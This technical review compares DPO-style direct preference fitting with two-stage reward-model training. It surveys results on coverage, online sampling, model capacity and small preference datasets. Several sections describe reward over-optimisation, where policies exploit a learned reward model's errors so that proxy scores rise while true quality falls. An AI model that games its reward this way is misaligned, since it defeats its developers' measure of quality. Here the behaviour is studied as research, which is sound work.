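Policies A and B have the same gap, h = 5, so they have the same DPO loss. With tau at 0.1, both also have an IPO loss of zero. Yet A has learnt to give the chosen response, while B almost always gives a response that nobody has judged. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that IPO controls the ratio between two responses but not how far either one moves from the reference policy.

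The two-stage objective separates A from B by giving B a larger KL penalty and by using the reward model's score for the third response. With beta at 0.1, the extra penalty is only about 0.1, so the score matters more. If the reward model overrates the third response, the second stage will move towards B as well.

Fisch and colleagues proved that a policy can be optimal under the DPO loss while putting nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data. Their proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that every response has its own free parameter. Under these assumptions, a policy is optimal if it gives zero probability to every rejected response and any probability above zero to every chosen one.

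They also worked out that, in a model that ignores word order, DPO training on the chosen response "yes it is" and the rejected response "no it is" shifts probability towards "yes yes yes", because "yes" is the word that best separates the two. The probability of "yes it is" eventually falls.

### Distilling reward models into the policy

The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose is to fit an explicit reward model on the preference pairs and then train the policy to reproduce its margins:

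distillation loss = [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh ]²

Here h is the log-ratio gap between y₁ and y₂. If the reward model gives one pair a margin of 2 and another a margin of 0.2, the targets for h at beta 0.1 are 20 and 2. IPO is the special case in which every labelled pair has the same margin. The targets are finite because the reward model's scores are finite. Training needs no sampling, since the reward model can score the whole dataset once in advance.

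If the pairs covered every possible response, the minimiser would be the exact solution of the penalised objective. On a limited set of pairs, policies A and B above still have equal losses. Fisch and colleagues therefore add a second term, γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the policy's own. It penalises the policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference model is likely to give. The divergence is 1.45 for policy A and 4.08 for policy B.

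The same term can be added to the ordinary DPO loss, a variant called pessimistic DPO. If the divergence is estimated from the two responses in the pair and the chosen response's probability is fixed, the best policy assigns the opposite label a probability of γ/β. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, that probability is 20%, so the best gap for a single label is 13.9, the same as for an 8-to-2 split. Label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain, works in a similar way.

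A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also distil from several. In each batch, the policy trains towards whichever reward model it already matches best, while a KL term keeps it near the reference policy. In the idealised version, this is equivalent to maximising the policy's improvement over the reference under the least favourable reward model in the set, minus the KL penalty.

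They tested these losses on summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model relabelled all the preference pairs and later scored the trained policies, so the true reward was known. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, compared with 61% in the full relabelled data. They tuned both baselines on validation data, trying seven values of beta for DPO and seven of tau for IPO.

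When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every distillation method did significantly better than both DPO and IPO, and distilling the set of five reward models generally worked best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best. IPO also has a squared loss with a finite target, so bounding the margin cannot account for the whole gain. On-policy data cannot account for it either, because all the methods trained on fixed responses. Distillation adds a margin for each pair, which a reward model has estimated from the whole dataset.

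The five-model set had an advantage, but Fisch and colleagues had created a length bias in the data themselves and trained the set's members on subsets with different length biases. They saw no gain when they instead used checkpoints from one reward model's training run. An engineer who doesn't know which bias to expect may therefore get little from a set of reward models.

On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons with no added bias, the gains were small. A language-model judge preferred the five-model policy to the supervised fine-tuned model 65.8% of the time, against 64.2% for DPO. Compared directly with DPO, the five-model policy won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%. Distillation from one reward model tied with DPO, with each winning 48.2% of the time.

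These results weaken the view that DPO needs only a better loss. Distillation is a two-stage method because it first fits an explicit reward model, although its policy loss resembles IPO's. Pessimistic DPO, which uses no reward model, showed no advantage over the distillation methods. The experiment also changed which pairs were in the training set but kept their labels correct, and 30,000 pairs is not a small dataset, so the results are evidence more about biased samples than about small or mislabelled ones.

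### Over-optimisation against a reward model

Overfitting in the first stage causes harm in the second, when optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by replacing human annotators with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the response with the higher gold score, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score as the measure of true quality.

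The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned reward went on rising. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with a and b depending on the reward model. The same rise and fall appeared when they used best-of-N sampling, which keeps the response that the reward model scores highest. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation.

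With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a loss close to chance, even though the labels contained no errors. One pass over four times as much data gave a much better gold score, but repeating the original data four times gave the same score as one pass. Regularisation cannot supply missing information, and in this experiment a separate reward model did not supply it either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for dataset size, so their curve cannot be used to predict how soon a policy will start to decline when its reward model was trained on only a few hundred pairs.

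Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, and only made the run settle sooner, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, but it weakens the case for treating the sampled penalty as a special strength of the two-stage method.

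### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in direct fitting. It compared DPO and IPO with SLiC, whose loss ignores a pair once its margin is large enough. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the margin m = βh. A negative number means the loss pulls the margin down.

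| Method | Loss | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 2 | −2 | −6 |

They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of beta for each loss. Each run made one pass over the data. GPT-4 then judged whether the policy's summaries for 256 held-out prompts were better than those in the dataset.

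With all three losses, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference, then fell as it moved further. In runs with a weak penalty, the best result often came within the first quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and further training made the policy worse. Results from 256 prompts have a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints are unreliable, but the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes. Another experiment, with Gemma 2 2B on helpfulness and harmlessness data, showed similar declines for DPO and SLiC.

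This is only partly the failure that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues predicted. In a single pass, the policy trains on each pair only once, so training cannot inflate a pair's margin by repeating it. Beta also clearly affected how far the policies moved, as the calculation for short runs suggests. SLiC, whose loss does not reward margins beyond 1, did about as badly as DPO. Infinite margins therefore cannot be the main cause of the decline in these runs.

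IPO did better than the other two losses. It generally ended closer to the reference policy at the same beta, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation with it. Only IPO pulls back a margin that has grown too large, which can happen because of updates on other pairs. That may explain its advantage over SLiC, though Rafailov and colleagues did not isolate this cause. But the performance of the weakest model, with 1 billion parameters, declined almost at once with all three losses.

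Their own explanation is that the preference pairs leave too much undetermined. Suppose a dataset contains one label ranking y₁ above y₂ and another ranking y₂ above y₁, and a third response is possible. The best margin is zero, so nothing diverges, but any policy that gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability minimises the DPO loss, whether that is 50% each or 1% each with 98% on the third response. The same policies minimise the IPO loss.

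One experiment tested which solutions training would reach when a small recurrent network was given three demonstrations and a single preference between two paths through a decision tree. All three losses moved substantial probability onto paths outside the preference data at each of the three values of beta tested. Repeated DPO runs distributed that probability differently.

In the summarisation runs, win rates first improved as the probability of the chosen response fell, and declined only later, so a falling probability does not by itself indicate this failure. DPO is known to exploit length, but penalising length did not prevent the decline.

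Rafailov and colleagues found that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fitted their win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, so the shared formula is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. We cannot tell from the two experiments which family over-optimises sooner, because their models, data and measures of quality differed. Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement.

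A fair test of better regularisation would train two-stage and direct methods on the same pairs and tune the regularisation of each with equal care. Rafailov and colleagues did not run two-stage methods for comparison, and they varied beta but kept the other settings from the original DPO code. Fisch and colleagues tuned their direct baselines more thoroughly, but their two-stage methods did not use on-policy data.

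More recent work tries to limit over-optimisation without bringing back the reward model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies with a DPO-like loss on separate parts of the dataset, then combine them by a worst-case rule that favours responses on which they agree. In the tabular setting, where each prompt-response pair is learned separately, their guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of one good policy, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO requires coverage of every policy that training might reach. Splitting the dataset is a drawback when comparisons are scarce, because five policies sharing 200 pairs would have only 40 each.

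## The case that sampling and model capacity decide the outcome

PPO with a reward model differs from offline DPO in its reward, its loss and the responses it trains on, so a win for PPO doesn't show which difference mattered. Two comparisons from 2024 leave this open. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues) found that a carefully configured PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues) found that PPO could beat DPO when it had a good reward model.

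Later experiments held more of these factors fixed. Some researchers now think that using a separate reward model matters less than whether the policy trains on its own samples and whether each model has enough capacity to represent what it is supposed to learn.

### What a fixed dataset has to cover

The sampling argument starts from a mismatch. A direct method learns from responses that somebody collected in advance, but training changes which responses the policy gives. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure the mismatch by the largest value of

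π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

over all prompts and responses, assuming that the dataset's responses come from the reference policy. If this ratio never exceeds C, a learned reward with an average squared error of e on the dataset has an average squared error of at most C · e on the policy's own responses.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response to a prompt once in 1,000 samples. If a dataset has 200 pairs for that prompt, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 responses is this one. A policy that always gives this response is 1,000 times as likely to give it as the reference policy is, so the policy's quality depends on a reward that the data barely constrain.

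Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO need "global" coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, which means one bound C must hold for every possible policy. For a language model, this bound is extremely large. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, a policy that always produces that response makes it about 10³⁰ times as likely as the reference does. The two-stage method needs only "local" coverage, where the bound must hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. With a KL divergence of at most 1, a policy can raise the probability of the one-in-1,000 response to about 22%, a ratio of about 220.

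The two-stage method can rely on the weaker condition because its KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, can keep the policy close to its reference. A DPO policy can end up at an infinite KL divergence from its reference. Song and colleagues' proof assumes that all true rewards lie within a fixed range, so this failure can occur even when annotators disagree, unlike the infinite margins that IPO was designed to prevent.

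Local coverage can still be poor. Within the same KL limit of 1, a policy can raise a response's probability from one in a million to about 9.5%, a ratio of 95,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio, and they have to assume the local bound is reasonable.

The result in their theorem depends on the explicit reward model as well as on sampling. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), comes closer to isolating the effect of sampling. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy, so it needs no reward model or new labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO had a higher GPT-4-judged win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. It also did better on general chat benchmarks, which suggests that fresh samples can help even when they are not scored.

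Coverage also helps explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. If every response in the dataset is mediocre, a good policy should make all of them less likely. Song and colleagues show that shared weights can let DPO do this by extrapolating to better responses outside the dataset. Without shared weights, DPO can raise the probability of bad responses instead.

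The argument is stronger when new labels are available during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO in batches, where the current policy generates each batch and an AI system or another live source labels it. Offline error shrinks only in proportion to √(C/n), where C now measures how well the original data cover the best policy. With batches, the first batch of about C comparisons moves the policy towards better responses, so the next batch covers them better. This advantage comes partly from new information about preferences, which a reward model fitted once to a fixed dataset cannot supply.

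### The same loss with fixed and fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested sampling directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by running the IPO loss in two ways with the same prompts. The offline version trained on the responses in the dataset. The online version trained on the policy's own responses, ranked by a preference model trained on the same dataset. They then used a separate "golden" preference model to compare each trained policy with a fixed baseline.

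On all four datasets, the online version generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and for comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models. Tang and colleagues pooled the offline results from many hyperparameter settings but used one fixed setting for the online runs, so poor offline tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

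They then looked for the cause of the gap. It also appeared with losses that do not contrast two responses, and it persisted when they made the policy network larger. Better responses in the offline dataset did not explain it. They thought coverage did not explain it either, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues.

However, the two groups use "coverage" somewhat differently. Tang and colleagues tested whether online training performs better because its responses are more diverse. Song and colleagues ask whether the data include the responses that training makes more likely, which a diverse dataset can still lack. Offline training did improve with a dataset generated by a model close to the starting policy. This suggests that relevance to the current policy matters more than variety, which is compatible with the theory of local coverage.

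If relevance is what matters, slightly outdated samples should work nearly as well as fresh ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied s, the number of training steps between updates to the copy of the model that generates responses. Training is fully online when s = 1. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses.

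They also trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Training | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) | Chat score (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
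| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Every online and semi-online run beat offline DPO, by about 4 to 5 points in maths and by at least 22 points on AlpacaEval. On the maths task, samples up to 100 steps old were as good as fresh ones, though Lanchantin and colleagues found the 100-step setting too unstable for chat. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less, with online DPO ahead on AlpacaEval and GRPO ahead on Arena-Hard. These results make it less likely that PPO's wins in the 2024 comparisons came from its loss function.

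These runs used no new human comparisons. For the chat prompts, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preference pair. For maths, a program, Math-Verify, checked each final answer against a known solution. Offline DPO got its labels from the same sources. Because every run relied on an explicit scorer, the experiment tests the effect of fresh versus stale responses and does not compare a reward model with direct fitting to human labels.

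The scorer, Athene-RM-8B, is also biased towards long responses, and the chat policies learned to write longer ones. AlpacaEval's win rate corrects for length, so longer responses are unlikely to account for the whole gain.

When human comparisons are few, the main difficulty is training a good reward model. A reward model barely better than chance, like those Gao and colleagues trained on their smallest datasets, can label any number of fresh samples, but many of its labels will be wrong. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, but their preference signal came from a reward model that others had already trained.

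### Why fresh samples help when they carry no new labels

Swamy and colleagues accept that online training works better but doubt that sampling is the reason, because the reward model's labels on fresh responses add no information about people's preferences. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling, by working backwards from the end of every possible response.

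Their summarisation experiments controlled the comparison more tightly than earlier work. The offline and online runs used the same optimiser (DPO), hyperparameters, supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and human data. The reward model also started from that checkpoint. The online run again used the best and worst of 25 samples per prompt, as ranked by the reward model.

Online DPO still performed better when both methods took the same number of gradient steps. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO by more than a second pass over the offline data did. Because the judge, GPT-4o, might have favoured the online summaries, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies by an objective that combines the likelihood of the human data with the KL penalty. A round of online training starting from the offline DPO policy improved this score as well.

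Because the runs used the same loss and regulariser, Swamy and colleagues conclude that weaker regularisation in DPO cannot explain the whole gap. They also note that HyPO, which adds the KL penalty that DPO lacks, still performs worse than fully online methods, and that online training does better on some tasks where staying near the reference policy has little value.

Another possibility is that redundant samples make a good policy easier to find, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original squares already determine the answer. In one test of this, the number of prompts was nearly tripled, the policy generated responses to the new prompts, and the reward model labelled them. The win rate hardly changed. Swamy and colleagues, who ran the test, favour the explanation that rewards are simpler to learn than policies.

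The prompt experiment is evidence against the idea that more samples always help, but it is weaker evidence against sampling itself. The original prompts may already have revealed most of the policy's common mistakes, so more prompts would add little. The information argument also applies only to preferences. Fresh samples show which responses the policy now produces, and the DPO loss on fixed pairs does not use that information. Working backwards through every possible response would make sampling unnecessary, but no real language model can be trained that way.

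One of Swamy and colleagues' own experiments fits the sampling view well. They built a dataset in which the supervised fine-tuned model had written all the summaries and GPT-4o had picked the winners, so the offline data were on-policy at the start of training. Online DPO from the same starting point now did only about as well as offline DPO, even though it used an explicit reward model. A further round of online DPO, sampling from the policy that offline DPO had produced, did improve the win rate. The advantage of online DPO thus returned once the policy no longer matched the fixed responses.

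The distillation runs by Fisch and colleagues, which paired an explicit reward model with fixed responses, also did little better than DPO on ordinary helpfulness data. Together, these results suggest that a reward model is useful largely because it can label responses outside the dataset. Sampling determines which responses it labels, and whether training on them helps depends on the reward model's accuracy.

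### Four combinations of reward and policy capacity

Fresh samples can't make up for a model that can't represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues isolate this problem by assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so any remaining difference comes from the model classes. They judge each policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Result |
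|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage method at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

When both classes are adequate, both methods find the best policy. Shi and colleagues illustrate the middle two cases with the same small example. It has three possible responses, two good ones with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The features of the bad response lie exactly halfway between those of the good ones. With beta at 0.1, the best unrestricted policy splits its probability between the good responses and has a value of 0.96.

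Suppose first that the policy is misspecified because its log-probabilities must be linear in these features. Raising one good response above the bad one then lowers the other good response below the bad one by the same log-ratio. DPO fits all the comparisons together, so these opposing effects cancel out. Its best fit gives all three responses equal probability, so the policy produces the bad response a third of the time and has a value of 0.67.

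The two-stage method is given the true reward and maximises its average. It can reach a value of 0.89 by giving one of the two good responses almost every time and dropping the other. The resulting policy is badly wrong about the dropped response but almost never produces it.

Now suppose that the policy can represent any distribution but the reward model has to be linear in the features. The same conflict then leads the reward model to give all three responses the same score, and policy optimisation can't recover the lost distinction between good and bad responses. Only the KL penalty is left to optimise, so the second stage returns the reference policy, with a value of 0.67. DPO reaches 0.96 because it fits the comparisons with the policy's own implicit reward instead of the linear reward model.

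When both classes are inadequate, the result depends on which method's reward does less harm. If the two classes can represent exactly the same rewards, the methods tie. If the policy class is richer, DPO often does better, but not always. In one counterexample, the policy has the linear restriction described above and the reward model can represent only a single, wrong reward. Because that reward happens to favour one good response over the other, the two-stage method achieves a value of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO.

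Capacity also changes what sampling can achieve. Shi and colleagues proved that when the policy class is misspecified but the reward model is adequate, online DPO may do no better than offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to make its loss approximate the true objective. When the policy and reward classes are both misspecified and match each other, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and the two-stage method. A reward from a restricted class cannot be accurate everywhere, so it helps to fit it on the policy's current responses. The two-stage method in this analysis cannot do this because it fits its reward model once, before the policy changes.

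In language models, a misspecified policy is probably more common than a misspecified reward model when the two are the same size, because only the policy has to encode future value. But engineers sometimes use a much smaller reward model. Shi and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They also suggest that a weak reward model may explain why DPO beat PPO in an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues.

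### Testing the four cases with GPT-2-large

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using prompts from a safety dataset. They used an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its scalar head and last block. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds.

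When the reward model and policy were both adequate, the two-stage method gained an advantage over DPO as the scale of the true reward increased, because the DPO loss then approximates the objective less well. The two-stage method also did better when only the policy was weak. DPO did better when only the reward model was weak, and when both were weak but the reward model was more restricted than the policy.

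These results agree with the theory, but the design favoured DPO whenever the reward model was weak. The DPO runs were online and received exact preference probabilities from the true reward for each new pair, while the weak reward model was trained on only a fixed set of 9,000 comparisons. DPO therefore had better labels and more relevant responses as well as a more capable model, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these advantages. The two-stage runs also replaced PPO with a regression that fits the policy's margins to the reward model's on fresh samples, so they provide little evidence about PPO's difficulties.

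Capacity is only part of the problem with a small dataset, because a model that could represent the true reward may still learn a wrong one from 200 pairs. Shi and colleagues treat this shortage of comparisons as an implicit form of misspecification. Using a larger policy in DPO or a larger reward model in the two-stage method increases capacity but doesn't add comparisons.

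## How each method fares with fewer comparisons

A reward model's advantage over direct preference fitting cannot keep growing as the dataset shrinks, because with no comparisons both methods rank unseen pairs at chance. Both also reach the same policy given unlimited comparisons and adequate model classes. If the reward model's advantage comes from learning faster, it must therefore be largest at some dataset size in between.

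Swamy and colleagues found a steady gap when they cut their summarisation data, but their online runs also used fresh samples. Shi and colleagues ran a cleaner test, training both rewards on the same fixed pairs and checking how well each ranked new ones.

### One model trained both ways

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on 5,000 question-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Its preference pairs have separate labels for which response is better and which is safer, and they tested each kind. They drew training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs and used each set to train one copy of the model with offline DPO and another as a reward model, under the same settings. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its own training pairs.

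Shi and colleagues report that, for both kinds of label, the reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. Their plot for the safety labels runs only from 54% to 64%, so the two methods were at most about ten points apart, and both were some 20 points or more less accurate on held-out pairs than on training pairs. Both methods therefore overfitted, but overfitting harmed the reward model less.

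This is the most direct evidence that an explicit reward needs fewer comparisons, and it is consistent with the sparse-reward theorems. But it comes from one dataset and a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Using the same settings for both methods may also have favoured one of them. DPO's gradient contains an extra factor of beta, so the learning rate and number of passes that suit a reward model may not suit DPO.

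Shi and colleagues also tested only the rewards and did not train policies against these small-data reward models. A policy trained that way could have exploited the models' errors, so a lead of a few points in ranking accuracy may not produce a better policy.

### Whether DPO is harder to fit

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, reports that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective well. It attributes this to the softmax, the function that converts a language model's raw scores for every token in its vocabulary into probabilities that sum to one. Raising the probability of one token therefore lowers the probability of the others, and the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, most of them rare.

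As a remedy, the paper proposes dropping the logarithm and softmax and building the implicit reward from the raw scores, and it reports that this makes a better reward. Because the raw scores are not log-probabilities, the derivation of DPO no longer guarantees that the trained model is the best policy for that reward. The paper recommends the change for algorithms such as PRIME, which use an implicit reward as a scorer.

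In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, DPO also reached 85% on its training pairs, so it did not lack the capacity to fit them. A task that needs more capacity may still need more examples because its solution is more complicated, but the workshop paper's capacity result does not establish this. The workshop paper is also preliminary, and its abstract still has "citation needed" beside the claim that implicit rewards often generalise worse.

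### How little data a reward model can use

Explicit reward models also have trouble with small datasets. The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found in 2022 held for reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They repeated the data to check whether small datasets simply gave the optimiser too few steps, but the gold score did not change, which is evidence against that explanation. Larger reward models generally improved faster above the threshold but did not reach it with many fewer comparisons. They warn that this last result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the set-up.

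Extra passes over the data can do more damage in DPO than in reward-model training. *VPO* (2024) notes that DPO often becomes unstable over several passes, partly because its margins grow without bound. Reward-model training also favours ever-larger margins, and the test by Gao and colleagues shows only that four passes did no measurable harm in one set-up.

A newer scaling law describes how slowly the benefit of extra comparisons grows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives an upper limit on how much true reward a policy can gain over its starting model:

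gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The analysis treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, so the comparisons give no information about any other response. The best a policy can do is choose the best response among those it has information about, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows roughly as σ√(2 log m).

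| Comparisons | Limit if p = 1 | Limit if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.6σ | 2.0σ |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 4.2σ |

When K is large enough not to matter, a thousandfold increase in data raises the limit by only 44% if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, but more than doubles it if only one in a hundred responses is relevant. Having less data therefore hurts more when comparisons carry over poorly between prompts. The law also implies that a policy trained on less data should stay closer to its starting model, because K should grow only in line with log(pM). If the dataset is 1,000 times smaller, the KL budget should be about 7 units smaller.

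The accompanying experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of the logarithm of M fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%, and the fit also held with noisy labels and best-of-N sampling.

The limit applies to any method that uses the comparisons, including DPO, so it gives no reason to prefer either family. It also assumes that rewards are independent, so it leaves out the difference between the two families, which is how well they generalise to responses that nobody has compared.

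### A few hundred labels

*D2PO* (2024) tested whether adding a reward model helps when the number of true labels is fixed and the policy trains on fresh samples. One method used the labels only to train the policy directly. The other also used them to train a reward model, which could then label more responses. With the same number of true labels, the method with a reward model reached a higher reward, or reached a given reward sooner, in three settings. The benefit was less clear on a maths task. A smaller chat experiment, limited to 500 labels, gave initial evidence of the same advantage.

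This comparison keeps sampling more constant than most do, so it is good evidence that a reward model can make better use of a few hundred labels. However, the number of policy updates could differ between methods, so some of the gain may come from extra training. *D2PO* also reports that one reward model's accuracy fell close to chance during training, so a reward model may need new labels to remain useful.

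Direct fitting on tens of fixed pairs can achieve very little. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model learned to write sonnets through supervised fine-tuning and then trained with DPO. Its output was scored with chrF, which measures how much the short character sequences in a text overlap with those in a reference text.

| Preference pairs | Best chrF | Gain over supervised fine-tuning |
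|---|---|---|
| 65, on prompts not used in fine-tuning | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 97, from the fine-tuning sonnets | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 325, from only 65 prompts | 41.46 | 0 |

The largest set did worst, and no DPO checkpoint trained on it beat the supervised starting point. Its 325 pairs repeated the same 65 prompts with slightly different rejected continuations. The gains in the other rows are small enough to be noise. The experiment had no reward model for comparison, and chrF is a crude measure of a sonnet's quality.

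A small set of pairs can also be more useful than its size suggests. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranked pairs by the difference between their implicit rewards and kept the most difficult tenth. Reward models trained on that tenth beat models trained on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, and DPO policies also benefited. But picking that tenth requires the full dataset, so the result doesn't apply to someone who can afford only a tenth of the labels. It also doesn't show which method is better, because the paper tested the reward models and the policies on different benchmarks.

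### Fifty answers from one user

Personalisation produces some of the smallest preference datasets, since few users will answer more than a hundred questions. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with several two-stage methods in this setting, training a separate model for each user. GPT-4o simulated the users by choosing actions for ten fantasy characters in role-play situations, and answers for eight profiles with different tastes in expertise, detail and tone. Each training set contained either 64 situations with three options each or 50 questions with four answers each.

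All the policies started from LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. A language-model judge used a five-point scale to score how well each response suited the user. The table gives the improvement over the untuned model. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the policy samples several responses and learns to imitate the one the reward model scores highest.

| Method | Role-play | Questions | Average | Win rate against untuned model |
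|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the user's answers | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 75.3% |
| Standard reward model, best-of-N | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 57.8% |
| Standard reward model, PPO | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 59.0% |
| Standard reward model, online DPO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 68.4% |
| Standard reward model, RFT | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 74.2% |
| 20-weight reward model, online DPO | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 77.8% |
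| 20-weight reward model, RFT | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 77.1% |

With a standard reward model, the two-stage method did no better than DPO on average, and with PPO it did much worse. The four rows for the standard reward model all use the same kind of model trained on the same answers, so the large differences between them come from how the second stage used its scores. Ranking held-out pairs better, as in the GPT-2 experiment, therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy from 50 answers.

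The two-stage method performed best on average only when Thonet and colleagues replaced the standard reward model with one that learns just 20 numbers per user. Even then, DPO had the best win rates on the question-answering task.

### Frozen features and a linear head

To build the 20-weight model, Thonet and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole questionnaire, without any user's choices, and asked it to list features on which the responses differ, such as humour. A small language model then scored every response on each feature. Only the weights on these scores depend on the user. The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. Learning the weights for eight users took about seven seconds on one processor, while full fine-tuning of the standard reward models took about 50 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

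Fully fine-tuned reward models ranked 96% to 99.8% of their training answers correctly but only 63% to 72% of the test answers. The 20-weight models scored 72% to 81% in training and 64% to 75% on the test. Guessing would score 33% on role-play and 25% on questions. When Thonet and colleagues reduced the training set to 32, 16 and 8 prompts, the best 20-weight model outscored the best standard one at every size.

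These accuracies also show that the threshold of 2,000 comparisons does not apply in every setting. Each simulated user had consistent tastes, and the options were designed to differ. Gao and colleagues used a broad mixture of instructions and compared responses sampled from a single policy, which are harder to tell apart.

Having fewer weights explained only part of the improvement. Low-rank adapters, which train a small number of added weights inside the network, also reduced overfitting but usually did no better than full fine-tuning on test answers. The quality of the frozen features mattered more. With LLaMA as the scorer, the 20-weight model barely beat full fine-tuning, at 63.9% against 62.6% on role-play and 71.0% against 70.9% on questions. With Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini, it led by 5.5 points on role-play and 3.3 on questions.

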